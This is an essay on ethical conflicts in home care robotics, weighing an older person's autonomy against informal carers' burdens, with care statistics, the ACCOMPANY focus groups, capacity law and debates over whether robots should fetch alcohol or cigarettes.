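# Conflicts between helping an older person and helping their informal carers in home care robotics

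## Older people, informal carers and robots in the home

A care robot is a machine that helps with daily tasks, monitors health or safety, or provides company to someone who needs support. Research groups have been building care robots for older people since the 1990s, partly in the hope that robots could make up for a shortage of people able to give care. Relatives and friends provide much of this care in the older person's home. A robot there therefore affects both the older person and their informal carers, and part of the ethical literature on care robots deals with what should happen when a robot helps one but disadvantages the other.

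### The care triad

The care triad consists of the older person, their informal carers and their formal carers. The older person is the householder, who decides how the day goes, does whatever they still can for themselves, and quite often looks after somebody else as well. An informal carer is a relative or friend who provides care, but not as a job. They may do the shopping, cooking and laundry, or sit with the person for days after an illness. A formal carer, such as a nurse or a home care worker, is paid to do things like change a dressing, help with a wash or check on medicines, and then leaves for the next client. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, found that formal carers emphasised having limited time, which they had to share fairly among clients. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, describe the robot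 as a fourth member joining a triad that already has conflicts, some of them between informal and formal carers.

About one in six UK adults (8.9 million) gave unpaid care in 2023–25, according to the Health Foundation's *Unpaid care* (2026), which draws on a survey that follows UK households over time. Most of them (61%) gave less than 20 hours a week, but 22% gave 35 hours or more, the equivalent of a full-time job. Women were almost twice as likely as men to give that much care. Among working-age carers, only 35% of those giving 35 hours or more also had paid work, compared with 68% of those giving less than 20 hours.

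The number of carers counted depends a good deal on the question. The 2021 census, which used different wording and methods, counted 5 million carers in England and Wales, or 9% of everyone aged five and over. The household survey's question covered help for anyone "sick, disabled or elderly", so its total of 8.9 million includes parents of disabled children and people caring for a young spouse.

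American figures are more relevant here. AARP's *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America’s 63 million Family Caregivers* (2025) covers care for people of all ages, but AARP, a membership organisation for older Americans, also counted those who care for someone aged 50 or over. There were 51 million of them in 2025, nearly one adult in five. On average, they spent 26 hours a week on care and had been caring for five years, up from 22 hours and 3.9 years in 2020. Three quarters lived with the person or within 20 minutes of them. Fifty is young for an "older person", and hours vary widely around the average. Still, a robot that saved or added even two or three hours a week for each of these carers would make a large difference.

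### Three uses for a care robot

Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, sorted care robots by three uses. The first is "to assist the elderly, and/or their carers in daily tasks". Their examples from Japan included a robot that spoon-feeds, an electric bathtub that washes and rinses the person in it, and Riba, a robot with a teddy bear's face that can lift someone from a bed into a wheelchair. From the United States they described EI-E, a robot that opens doors and drawers on command and picks up objects from flat surfaces. The second use is monitoring a person's behaviour and health, for instance whether they have fallen or taken their tablets. The third is companionship, as with robot pets and machines that talk. A single robot can combine all three uses, and ethicists usually imagine robots of this kind.

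The "and/or" in the first use covers two different benefits. A feeding robot might let a man with shaking hands eat when he likes, or it might free his wife from an hour of feeding him, and it could do either without the other. Sharkey and Sharkey themselves asked whether such robots exist to help the older person or to cut costs and lighten the carers' workload. Jenkins and Draper later objected that the phrase can suggest that assisting older people and assisting their carers are the same thing, which they often are not.

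### What home robots can do in 2026

Companionship and reminders are the most developed uses of home care robots, since they need little more than a voice, a screen and some sensors. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) reports that, apart from robot vacuum cleaners, the closest thing many older adults have to a care robot is a speaker with a voice assistant such as Alexa. Some companies have built on this idea with tabletop companions like ElliQ, which swivels but cannot move around the home.

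The same report describes a more ambitious trial in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian Marquis, who is 59, has dementia and lives with a brain injury from a car crash. His wife Brenda cares for him from a motorised wheelchair, and the couple could not find enough paid help. Several times a day a wheeled robot rolls out from its charging station, asks Brian whether he wants to exercise and, if he agrees, plays a workout video on its screen. It also reminds him about medication and nudges him to eat lunch or drink water. Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist whose university laboratory runs the trial, told the reporter that her aim is to reduce the care burden, meaning the time, effort, money, worry and damage to health that caring costs a carer. (The term does not imply that carers resent what they do.)

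The Marquises' robot is a Stretch 4. According to Hello Robot's *Stretch Assist*, the manufacturer designed it for people with significant mobility impairments but does not yet sell it for individual use. In the company's earlier pilots, users with such impairments controlled the robot themselves through a phone app.

Humanoid robots are also starting to reach homes, though seldom for care. On its sales page, *NEO*, 1X promises US deliveries of its household humanoid from 2026 and "basic autonomy" for early owners. If the robot has not learned a complex task, a 1X employee can supervise it remotely at a scheduled time. Abdullahi reports in *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* that the company eventually wants the robot to help elderly parents and disabled people, but admits it is still refining such uses. In China, People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial*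 (2026) reports that a Wuhan firm plans to lend 100 humanoids to ordinary households for housework, free of charge, from the third quarter of the year. Humanoids pose a particular danger to a frail person, ABC News points out, because a robot can trip and fall on them.

Home robots still cannot lift a person, more than a decade after Riba. Shao (2026), in *'I do want a robot to lift my dad'*, quotes Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, wishing for a machine that could help his 85-year-old father into bed. At the same event, Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the robot maker Agility, guessed that it would be twenty or thirty years before robots do the chores in people's houses. 1X is already taking orders for NEO, but that robot comes with a human on call. Hurst's worry is partly about touch, because simulations do not capture every physical contact a robot will have. Insurers and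 safety regulators will also want to be satisfied before machines handle people. Stanford University's *Researchers prepare robots for an aging society* (2026) lists soft inflatable lifters and robots that accompany a person on a walk among the university's projects.

Fetching things, which matters most to the ethical debate, falls somewhere in between. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype with a cabinet whose drawers open at the press of a button in a phone app and a cart that travels only to preset spots. They propose to build a version that can interpret a request like "Bring me that". In *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty*, Higgins, Potter and colleagues (2025) found abundant research on assistive robots but few deployable ones on the market.

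The cases that ethicists discuss differ in how close they are to current technology. Robots that repeatedly remind people to take their medication already exist, and any tablet computer gives access to online poker. But a frail man cannot yet buy a robot that will reliably find the whisky on request, bring it to his chair and follow some policy on whether it should. Conflicts over prompting and reporting can therefore arise now, while work on conflicts over fetching and refusing is mostly about preparing rules before such robots are available.

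### The ACCOMPANY focus groups

Hardly any older people have lived with a home care robot, so researchers have usually had to describe one to them and ask their opinions. The study that comes up most often in this debate was part of ACCOMPANY (Acceptable Robotics Companions for Ageing Years), a European project that worked with Care-O-bot 3, a mobile robot with one arm, in a home fitted with sensors. The robot was intended for an older person who lived alone and was mentally able, but whose physical health and memory were starting to decline. It was meant to provide both help and enablement, which means helping a person keep or regain abilities, sometimes by not doing a task for them.

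Draper and Sorell, the project's ethicists, had already proposed six values for such a robot: autonomy, safety, enablement, independence, privacy and social connectedness. They had argued that autonomy should win when these collide. The focus groups were a way of checking that ranking against the reactions of people who might live with the robot or care for someone who did. There were 21 groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Draper, Sorell and colleagues, in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, give the breakdown: nine groups of older people (55 participants, aged 62 to 95), six of informal carers (30) and six of formal carers (38). Every group discussed the same four invented people, each of whom has a Care-O-bot:

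- **Marie**, 78, has leg ulcers that will heal better if she walks, but she ignores the robot's prompts, has it fetch her water and tells her nurse that she is moving more.
- **Frank**, 89, talks about fishing with one old friend about once a month, and his daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online fishing forum.
- **Nina**, 70, has been rude to her daughter and her cleaners since a stroke, and her robot withholds help until she says please and thank you.
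- **Louis**, 75, falls about once a week and loses money at online poker, and his daughters-in-law want the robot to report the falls and block the poker site.

Facilitators ran the sessions in the local language using a shared list of prompts. The researchers then searched the transcripts for the six values and for anything the framework did not cover.

### Capacity, autonomy and independence

Whether Louis's family may stop him playing poker depends first on whether he has capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at the time it must be made. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults have capacity. Someone lacks it for a given decision only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable, at that time, to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision.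 Capacity can therefore vary between decisions and over time. A woman may be able to choose a second glass of wine but unable, in the same week, to decide on the sale of her house. A diagnosis of dementia does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity.

Under the Act, an unwise decision is also not enough to show that a person cannot decide, so Louis's daughters-in-law cannot treat his losses as proof that he lacks capacity. They would have to show that an impairment makes him unable to understand or weigh what losing the money means. Participants in all three countries reasoned in much the same way without consulting any statute. Jenkins and Draper quote a Dutch formal carer who pointed out that nothing in the story describes Louis as "mentally limited".

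Autonomy means setting one's own goals and choosing how to pursue them. Independence means being able to act on one's choices without other people's permission, help or resources. Marie's case shows that a person can be autonomous without being independent. She prefers to stay in her chair and have the robot bring her water, which is an autonomous choice. Suppose that after a year she can no longer manage the walk to the kitchen, and the robot breaks down. Her wish for a drink is just as autonomous as before, but now she has to ask a neighbour to bring it. Draper and Sorell report that some participants were concerned that a robot which fetches and carries could leave its user less able to do so, and in need of more care. The nurse in the story suggests a form of enablement instead, in which Marie walks to the kitchen with the robot and it carries the drink back.

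### How far the focus groups can be trusted

The participants were reacting to stories, which is different from living with a robot that refuses a request. Draper and Sorell wrote the stories to set the six values against one another, and they concede that this almost certainly biased the results, since other scenarios might have brought out other values. Many participants came from panels that the project had already set up. The researchers do not count opinions or generalise from them, so the study can show what kinds of reasons people give but not how many people hold them. The informal carers were the smallest of the three sets of participants, and only four of the 30 were British.

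The choice of users matters more for this question. All four characters live alone and have mental capacity, as the project's design brief required. Yet the Health Foundation found that people who provide many hours of care are more likely to do so in their own home, and nearly one in four of the carers in AARP's count look after someone with a memory problem or dementia. A household like the Marquises', where the carer and the person they care for share one flat and one robot, meets neither condition, so the study doesn't cover it.

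## Why helping an older person is not always helping their carers

The phrase "the elderly, and/or their carers", from *Granny and the robots*, is the target of an argument that Jenkins and Draper build around an alcoholic drink. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. A robot helps an older person get an alcoholic drink.
2. The drink makes the person's health worse.
3. Because their health is worse, they need more care.
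4. Human carers have to provide that care.
5. So the robot has assisted the older person in a way that sets back their carers.

Jenkins and Draper say only that such a drink "may" worsen someone's health, but one believable case is enough to show that helping an older person is different from helping their carers. How often helping the person fails to help their carers depends on how often the drink harms the person's health and how often that harm makes more work for the carers. A small sherry before dinner rarely leads to more care, but half a bottle a night might, for a man who is already unsteady on his feet. Even then, the extra work reaches his family only if he has relatives who look after him and they don't pass it on to paid carers. If a neighbour would have brought the bottle anyway, the robot has not added to anyone's work. An illness that shortens a life can also reduce the total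 amount of care, so worse health doesn't always mean more work for others.

The argument leaves open whether the robot should fetch the drink, which depends largely on the older person's right to choose.

### Wants and interests

In a footnote, Jenkins and Draper themselves raise the objection that a drink that damages someone's health doesn't help them. If that's right, the robot hasn't helped anyone, and the example fails.

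The objection relies on one of two meanings of "assist". Desire-based assistance is helping someone get what they want. Interest-based assistance is helping someone in a way that is good for them, whether or not they want it. If a man with liver disease asks for whisky, a robot that brings it gives him desire-based assistance, while one that withholds it may be giving him interest-based assistance. Austria's bioethics commission was thinking of interest-based assistance when it imagined a robot that could stop people "pouring themselves a third glass of wine". A systematic review by Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, lists this idea among the benefits robots could bring older people.

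Jenkins and Draper reply that helping an older person can set back a carer whether "helping" means satisfying desires or promoting interests. Their only example is the man with liver disease, which is not enough to support this reply. If helping him means promoting his interests, the best thing for him is to go without the whisky. That also spares his daughter the extra care, so their interests no longer conflict, though he may well be angry with her and the robot.

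Alcohol can still produce a conflict on this reading if a person's interests include more than health. The same footnote counts pleasure as a benefit that need not depend on desire. For example, a 92-year-old woman's evening sherry might be the best part of her day but leave her needing help to get to bed. She may be better off overall with the sherry, while her daughter has to stay an hour longer. But people will disagree about how to weigh the pleasure against the unsteadiness, so this is a weak test of the reply.

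For the rest of their paper, Jenkins and Draper use "interests" to cover desires as well, which makes conflicts easy to find. When they discuss Louis, who doesn't want the robot to tell his family about his falls, they say his desire to control the reporting is enough to count as an interest. By that standard, a daughter who merely dislikes her father's drinking has an interest, just like a daughter who gets up at night to look after him. Their complaints deserve different answers, so it helps to distinguish desires from interests for carers too.

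### Staying at home

A robot that lets someone go on living at home is a better test. In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Sorell and Draper (2014) describe telecare (sensors and alarms that can summon outside help) as a way to extend the time older people can live at home instead of in a hospital or residential home. A capable robot would presumably extend it further.

Suppose an 84-year-old widow has mental capacity, knows everyone in her street and sleeps badly anywhere else. With a robot to fetch things and call for help, she can manage at home for another three years. Her son drives over four evenings a week, does her washing and answers the phone at night. In a residential home, staff would do most of this. She wants to stay at home, and let us assume that this is also best for her. The robot then assists her whether assisting means doing what she wants or what is best for her,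 but it also commits her son to three more years of evening visits and broken nights. Jenkins and Draper's reply therefore holds on either reading, so we don't need to settle whether a drink can be good for someone.

A formal carer in one of the Dutch focus groups, who had seen something similar, said that when people want to stay at home, "this has consequences", even if they would prefer that it didn't. She thought nobody could force Louis to change, but his children could tell him that they would not be able to keep looking after him.

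If the widow would have stayed at home regardless, the robot saves her son work. It leaves him worse off only if she would otherwise have moved into residential care. Even then, he may be glad that she is at home, and residential care has its own burdens, including fees and long drives to visit. Her interests also depend on his, because she may lose her home after all if he collapses from exhaustion. Their interests still differ, though, because three tiring years that stop short of a collapse are bad for him and not for her.

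The burden on a carer can also consist entirely of worry. Sorell and Draper say that technology designed around its user can reduce the burden on carers but "need not do so". They imagine an older person who uses it to arrange private visits from someone younger, whom the family suspects of being after money. If the family is wrong, the visits may be very good for the older person, but the relatives will still worry.

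### Four ways the effects can fall

In the drink example, the older person benefits now and the care burden comes later. He usually suffers later too, since he is the one who falls ill, so his future interests align with his daughter's and conflict with what he wants this evening. The delay also makes the harm easy to miss, because each glass seems harmless and no one can say afterwards which of them led to the hospital stay.

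Relief for a carer can also restrict or isolate the older person. Sharkey and Sharkey describe the CareBot, a robot whose maker suggested that it could watch over someone and remind them about medicine while their carer took time off. But a daughter who can look in on her mother through a robot's camera may visit less often, and the mother loses company that a face on a screen does not fully replace. Sharkey and Sharkey report that Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In The Hands Of Machines*, opposed using robots to clean floors because the cleaner's visit is a chance to talk to someone. Sharkey and Sharkey also worry about restraint. A system that locks the door when its user tries to leave would let the family sleep, but it would be close to "imprisonment in the home without trial".

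Relief of this kind may not last. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a five-year study by Wilson and colleagues of 823 older people in Chicago, in which lonelier people were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. This is only a correlation, and people in the early stages of dementia may withdraw from company before diagnosis. But if loneliness does contribute to dementia, a robot that replaces visits could eventually leave the family with more care to provide.

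Carers also do not share a single set of interests for a robot to serve, because they can shift work onto one another. In another example involving alcohol, Jenkins and Draper describe an informal carer who gives an older relative a drink to stop them complaining or to help them sleep. This gives the carer a quiet evening, but if the drinking harms the older person, the extra care may fall to the same carer or equally to a sister who takes over at weekends or a visiting nurse. A robot that reported the drink to the formal carers would protect them against the informal carer's interests. Jenkins and Draper also see a risk that relatives will do less once a robot has arrived, perhaps because they resent it for taking over their tasks. Formal carers would then have more to do, or the older person would get less care overall.

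Both the older person and the carer can gain, most clearly from help with lifting. A machine that moves a man safely from bed to wheelchair protects his wife's back and lets him get up when he likes rather than when she has the strength. Help with getting to the toilet can also benefit both. Sharkey and Sharkey retell a woman's account of finding her husband in hospital close to tears, after he had spent an hour and a half asking for a bottle to urinate in. They suggest that a robotic wheelchair that came when called and took its user to the toilet could prevent this, and that some people might prefer a machine to a person for intimate tasks. At home, such a wheelchair would also save a carer from being on call all day.

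However, Sharkey and Sharkey argue that if a carer uses the same lifting machine to move someone without asking, the person may feel like an object and have even less control than when people did the lifting. So whether the older person benefits depends on how the carer uses the machine, but it reduces the strain on the carer's back either way.

### Evidence that both sides gain

Advocates of care robots often assume that the devices both improve users' well-being and autonomy and save scarce care resources, for instance by taking routine tasks off human carers. Haltaufderheide, Lucht and colleagues (2023) call this the double-benefit argument in *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*. To test it, they gathered studies that compared such devices with an alternative, such as usual care or a soft toy, or compared users before and after. They found 39 reports with 1,791 participants in all,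 but half the studies had 25 participants or fewer.

The results give the argument little support. Some devices, mainly a robotic seal called Paro, may improve users' well-being and autonomy, although this seems to depend heavily on who uses them and where. Some groups of users did worse with a device. The little evidence on efficiency suggested that the devices could be more effective than standard care but were "far less effective than plush toys or placebo devices".

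That is a poor result for an expensive robotic seal, but it is little evidence about robots that lift people, because the review covered devices that interact with people socially. Its question about efficiency also concerned care resources in general rather than family carers' time. In *The impact of assistive devices on community-dwelling older adults*, Marasinghe, Chaurasia and colleagues (2022) searched for research on whether assistive devices affect the hours of informal care that people aged 65 and over receive. They found two relevant articles among 1,391 records. So far, claims that a robot will save a family time rest mostly on reasoning about what the robot does.

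### Whom the robots are built for

Jenkins and Draper want designers to notice when a robot's help for an older person makes things worse for the carers. Sharkey and Sharkey have the opposite worry, that robots may lighten carers' workload without improving older people's lives. They argue from human rights that older people's welfare matters as much as anyone else's, so robots used in their care should benefit them and not just reduce the burden on the rest of society. They think designers often concentrate on the carers instead.

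They offer no survey of designs to show how often this happens, and projects vary. Sorell and Draper say the ACCOMPANY project's designers meant their robot to respond to the user's wishes before anyone else's, rather than to represent the family in the house and free up the carers' time. The case of the widow's son shows that a robot built for the older person can be hard on the family. A robot built to relieve a carer can also treat the older person well. Momotaz Begum's stated aim in the New Hampshire trial is to reduce the care burden, but the robot still asks Brian Marquis whether he wants to exercise before it plays the video.

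Sharkey and Sharkey's proposals mostly concern how people use robots. They would require any robot that moves a person to ask permission first. Guidelines could limit how long someone may be left alone with a robot. A companion robot might track how much human contact its owner has and alert carers when there is too little. This alert would protect the older person by giving the carers more to do.

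The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Sharkey and Sharkey want older people's quality of life to come before "convenience to the system of care". An exhausted wife's health is more than a convenience, and they do not say that it counts for nothing. Jenkins and Draper accept that older people's vulnerability may give their care a higher priority. But they also hold that older people's interests should sometimes give way to their carers', and it is harder to say when.

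### Conflict in the 2025 review

Leineweber and colleagues screened 1,518 publications on social robots in elderly care and included 248, which gives some idea of how the wider literature treats these conflicts. They sorted the ethical points into opportunities, hazards and unsettled questions, and divided the opportunities and hazards according to whether they affect care recipients, care providers (including relatives), or society and the healthcare system. They aimed to describe the debate, so they did not judge which arguments are good. A journal version, *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, followed in February 2026.

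This scheme places conflict between older people and carers under several headings. It lists Jenkins and Draper's claim that helping one may not help the other as a hazard to care recipients' emotional well-being, labelled "Suffering from conflicts with care providers about usage of social robot". It also lists damage to relationships among the hazards for care providers. There is no settled answer to whose interests should have priority.

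The first of these labels covers only half of the argument. It describes the conflict as something that upsets the older person, but in the drink example the older person may be content while the carer loses. The review recognises that robots can make carers' work harder, but the extra tasks it mentions in its main text are supervising and cleaning the robot. It does not mention looking after someone whose health has suffered because the robot did what they asked. This may be partly because the review covers robots whose main purpose is social interaction, and a machine that fetches whisky is at the edge of that category.

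## The older person's right to choose, tested on alcohol, tobacco and food

If a robot can bring its user a drink that will harm them, someone has to settle how much the user's own choice should count. Sorell and Draper gave their answer in 2014, in the ranking that they later checked with the ACCOMPANY focus groups: autonomy should normally win when it conflicts with the other five values. Besides autonomy and independence, the framework contains four values, which they define roughly as follows:

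- enablement: having the means to act on one's choices, or access to them
- safety: being able to avoid pain and harm without difficulty
- privacy: being able to act on one's choices unobserved
- social connectedness: seeing friends and family regularly, and being able to meet new people safely if one wants to

All six belong to ordinary adult life, and Sorell and Draper extend them to later life unless there is a reason not to. A robot can partly make up for the isolation and physical decline that might seem to be such reasons, so an older person who has one should be able to live much as other adults do.

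Their case for putting autonomy first starts from the fact that old people are still adults with their own lives to live. A middle-aged man may rely on his daughter for meals and laundry, and his family may dislike his friends, but nobody thinks their dislike settles whom he may see. Anyone who would treat his 85-year-old father differently has to point to something about old age that makes a person less able to run their own life. Being unsteady or forgetful is not enough, since plenty of younger people are too, and they keep the right to make their own mistakes.

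### How much harm is too much

Sorell and Draper allow that autonomy can give way when respecting it would threaten the user's life or cause major injury. They deny that this makes safety the supreme value, because many risks lead only to minor or survivable harm. Their example is an older person who would rather put up with a week of bruises than stay seated or use a walking frame. A robot should not stop that person from getting up, and perhaps its user should be able to switch off its prompts about the frame. What counts as major harm changes with age, since a fall that does little harm to a 45-year-old may be serious at 90. They still want a high threshold for overriding autonomy, because an overcautious robot could leave its user with hardly any choices to make.

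Sorell and Draper also describe a range of cases. At one end, a user refuses all cooperation with a robot meant to keep them mobile. At the other, a robot obeys every request, including one to drop its user from a balcony, an example from Sharkey and Sharkey. Excessive eating, drinking and smoking fall in between. Sorell and Draper compare these with public health disputes, where what people want is often bad for them, but they do not say what the robot should do.

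The threshold is hard to apply to eating, drinking and smoking because their harm builds up over time, whereas a fall is a single event. One cigarette does very little harm, so no request would ever reach the threshold if designers judged each cigarette separately. If they judged the whole habit, which can kill over forty years, the robot would have to refuse every smoker, and smoking would no longer be a case in between. It would be better to measure the difference that the robot's help would make from now on. A woman of 88 who has smoked since her teens would still get some benefit from giving up, but less than she would have at 40.

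Sorell and Draper's reason for refusing the balcony request is that a robot could not normally tell whether the request was competent and autonomous. But a robot is no better at telling whether a request for gin is competent. The difference is that a nurse who finds that someone has been drinking unwisely for a week can still intervene, whereas nobody can undo a fall from a balcony. The less reversible the harm, the more a robot's inability to judge its user's state of mind counts in favour of refusing. This fits a high threshold for refusing drink and cigarettes, where there is usually time for a person to assess the user's capacity.

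### The argument for compliance

Sorell and Draper's reasons support an argument that a robot should bring its user unhealthy things on request, although they do not set it out in this form:

1. Competent adults are entitled to risk their own health.
2. Old age and frailty do not remove that entitlement.
3. A robot that makes up for someone's lost strength should not withdraw its help because the person wants something unhealthy.
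4. So a robot should bring a competent older person the drink, cigarette or cake they ask for.

Extending a right to take risks to include a robot's help relies on the difference between making a decision and carrying it out. Maitland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, takes this distinction from the ethicist Bart Collopy, who separates "decisional" from "executional" capacity. A woman whose arthritis stops her opening a bottle of wine has lost some of her executional capacity but none of her decisional capacity. If other people then decide whether she may have the wine, they treat her physical limitation as if it made her unable to decide.

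Collopy warned that carers make this mistake, reading "physical frailty as cognitive frailty". Maitland adds that health workers most often question a frail patient's ability to decide when the patient disagrees with their advice. Her main example is Mrs White, an 83-year-old who has had a broken hip and lives among piles of newspapers and her cats' feeding dishes. Mrs White turns down extra help and a move to assisted living. These refusals do not show that she cannot decide, though a visitor may think them unwise.

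The distinction gives the argument for compliance much of its appeal. If an electric wheelchair stopped at the door of any shop selling alcohol, its user could fairly complain that where he went was none of the manufacturer's business. A robot that brings everything from the kitchen except the whisky seems open to the same complaint. In *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018), the Austrian Bioethics Commission makes the related point that robots can make older people less dependent on having a carer present, but only if the older people themselves control the technology.

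The claim about age is the most secure of the premises, but it needs qualifying. Haighton, Steer and Nichol (2024), in *Domiciliary Carers’ Perspectives on Alcohol Use by Older Adults in Their Care*, note that older people develop problems at lower levels of drinking than younger people. The average person aged 50 or over also takes at least four prescribed medicines, and many of these do not mix with alcohol. Each drink is therefore likely to do more harm, and a frail person sooner reaches the point where Sorell and Draper would put safety before choice. A robot can then refuse a 90-year-old more often than a 45-year-old, even though both have the same right to choose. That is fair if the danger to the 90-year-old is greater, but not if the designers simply used age as a substitute for assessing it.

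### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. Soft paternalism interferes only where there is reason to doubt that the choice is the person's own, for instance because they are confused or don't know an important fact. The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the example of a man about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. A passer-by may pull him back, since he has no wish to fall into the river. Hard paternalism overrides the choice of someone who is competent and knows the risks. If the man had read a warning sign and said he would cross anyway, pulling him back would be hard paternalism.

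The argument for compliance rules out hard paternalism but allows soft paternalism, and addiction is the obvious case for it. A dependent drinker may know that alcohol is destroying his liver and still be unable to weigh that knowledge against the craving, which could mean that he lacks the capacity to decide whether to drink.

Heavy drinking does not prove that a person lacks the capacity to choose. *Bring me my alcohol!* (Christiansen and Nielsen, 2022) draws on interviews with 31 older people, relatives, care workers and managers in a Danish municipality. One of the older people, Hans, receives home care and drinks 20 to 25 beers a day. He told the interviewer that he likes alcohol, is not dependent on it and doesn't want to involve others in his drinking. Dependent drinkers often deny that they have a problem, so neither his account nor the amount he drinks is enough to establish whether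 he has capacity. His capacity may also change during the day, since he could be sober when he asks for his first beer and drunk when he asks for his twentieth.

In two of the studies that Haighton and colleagues reviewed, even home carers, who knew the drinker, could not say where normal drinking ended and problem drinking began. A robot that counts bottles is unlikely to do better on its own. It could apply a doctor's assessment of the person's capacity but could not replace that assessment.

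Some interference is easier to accept because it leaves other options open. Draper and Sorell report that some focus group participants were content for Louis's family to swap his walking sticks for a frame, since he could still get about. Some would also have blocked the poker site on his robot, because he could gamble in other ways. Draper and Sorell call this "weak paternalism". It is a mild form of hard paternalism rather than soft paternalism, because nobody had shown that Louis's choices were impaired. The same reasoning could excuse a robot that won't bring wine to someone who can walk to the fridge or telephone a shop, but for someone who can do neither, the refusal amounts to a ban.

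It also matters who made the rule. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, discuss "robot-mediated paternalism", in which a robot acts for the benefit of users who may not know about or agree with its aim. They asked 21 adults to imagine household robots under four kinds of control and to rate how far they would feel in charge. Ratings fell when a robot acted by itself, and fell further when a third party programmed or operated it. Participants gave high ratings when they imagined having taught the robot themselves, even though it then worked on its own.

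A widower would probably feel quite differently about a two-drink limit he had set himself than about one set by his son. This is an inference from a small survey. All the participants were between 18 and 34, and they ranked robots for jobs like feeding a dog or fetching medicine, not for refusing a request.

### Supplying a drink and leaving someone to drink

A person's right to drink does not entitle them to have someone else pour the drink. A neighbour does the man next door no wrong by declining to buy him cigarettes, but would wrong him by taking cigarettes out of his pocket. The argument for compliance works only if a robot's refusal is more like taking the cigarettes than declining to buy them.

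Whether a robot's refusal restricts the user's autonomy depends on what the user can do without the robot. Sorell and Draper intend their robot for tasks that people are unable to do, not ones they are unwilling to do. They also accept that refusing a task the user could reasonably do herself need not work against her autonomy. If Marie, the woman with leg ulcers in the focus group stories, can walk to the biscuit tin, a robot that won't fetch the biscuits does not deprive her of them, and the walk may help her legs. But if a man cannot leave his chair, and his robot has replaced the home help who used to do his shopping, a robot that won't bring him whisky has in effect taken it away.

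Even then, a robot helps more directly with drinking or smoking than a wheelchair that carries its user to the shop. It finds the bottle, pours the drink and perhaps holds the lighter, and somebody had to design each of those steps. A manufacturer or a health service might reasonably not want to take part, and whoever owns the robot may also claim a say. Their position is a little like that of a home care worker whose client asks them to buy gin.

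### Home care workers asked to buy alcohol

Home care services have gone decades without agreeing on what carers should do about clients' drinking. In *Alcohol misuse in older people* (1997), Herring and Thom argued that home carers were well placed to respond to risky drinking, but found barriers to a more active role. They recommended training, information and services that carers could call on. Herring and Thom also examined policies on buying alcohol for clients in three areas of London and found a lack of written guidelines, according to Karlsson and Gunnarsson's *Squalor, chaos and feelings of disgust*. About twenty years later, Swedish municipalities had no explicit policy on buying alcohol for clients with drinking problems. Practice ranged from never providing alcohol to providing it for everyone who asked.

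Haighton and colleagues reviewed 14 qualitative studies covering at least 329 home carers, most of them paid. Buying alcohol came up as an issue in more than a third of the studies. In two British studies, carers bought it. "You'll take her shopping, say, on a Wednesday and buy all of it," one said. Carers in an American and a Swedish study had rules against buying it, some of them self-imposed. In another English study, some carers bought it and others did not. These differences show that carers have no settled practice for robot designers to copy. The interviews cannot show how common each practice is, and Haighton and colleagues judged only two of the 14 studies to be of high quality.

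A worker who refuses to buy alcohol for a client may still feel involved in the client's drinking. Karlsson and Gunnarsson ran three focus groups with home care workers in the Stockholm region about clients with severe drinking problems. The workers felt that they helped keep the drinking going by washing these clients and cleaning up after them. If they were right, a robot that never handles alcohol could also sustain heavy drinking by mopping the floor and heating soup. Few people would conclude that the robot should stop doing these chores. So a robot's help cannot be withheld solely because it contributes to a harmful habit.

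Some of the workers' reasons for refusing do not apply to robots. A care worker has a conscience and a professional code, and may fear a client who turns violent when drunk. With a robot, any objection has to come from the people who decide what it may fetch, and they may never meet the client. A worker who hesitates to fetch gin can see that the client has stopped eating or that unpaid bills are piling up, and can tell someone.

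Care homes have come closer to a clear position. *Care homes and alcohol* (Cenic-Leyshon, 2026) describes research in Wales for the charity Alcohol Change UK. One resident with mental capacity drank a bottle of red wine every night, and staff worried about his health, his moods and his risk of falling. A senior manager reminded them that "it's still his decision to drink that amount". Almost half of the staff who answered the survey had supported residents with alcohol dependence, but fewer than one in five had received any training about alcohol.

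Dutch law is broadly in line with the Welsh manager's view. According to *Shared Decision‐Making on Drinking Alcohol in Older Adults*, the Care and Compulsion Act, which has applied since January 2020, makes it illegal to restrict people in care against their will unless there is a risk of serious harm to them or to others. This exception is close to Sorell and Draper's threshold and has the same difficulty, because it is unclear whether drinking a bottle of wine a night for years is a serious harm.

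### What older people and carers accept

Participants in Draper and Sorell's focus groups mostly accepted a robot that reminded people to take prescribed medicine. They were divided over using one to prevent smoking, drinking, inactivity or a poor diet, because many doubted that a robot should limit people's freedom to take risks with their own health. A Dutch formal carer objected to using the robot that demands good manners from Nina "as a power to change the behaviour of an adult woman". A British informal carer was more willing to set limits and would not have programmed Marie's robot to bring her treats, since she did not need them.

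The contrast between medicine and alcohol may partly reflect the kind of interference involved, since a person can ignore a reminder but not a robot's refusal to bring wine. In every type of group, participants were happy with persuasion as long as the older person could still say no, so they might well have accepted a robot that suggested a smaller glass. It is hard to be sure because none of the four stories involves alcohol or tobacco. Participants also saw that a robot's refusal can itself be dangerous. Some worried that Marie would become dehydrated if the robot kept refusing to bring her water.

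Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked a wider mix of people about a nursing home robot that would find residents, remind them about therapy appointments and accompany them to the therapy room. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Interviews began with open questions about what mattered in each of the robot's tasks. Participants then chose the three most important values for each task from 14 cards, each defining one value. The researchers also held two focus groups, and showed residents a real robot in one of them.

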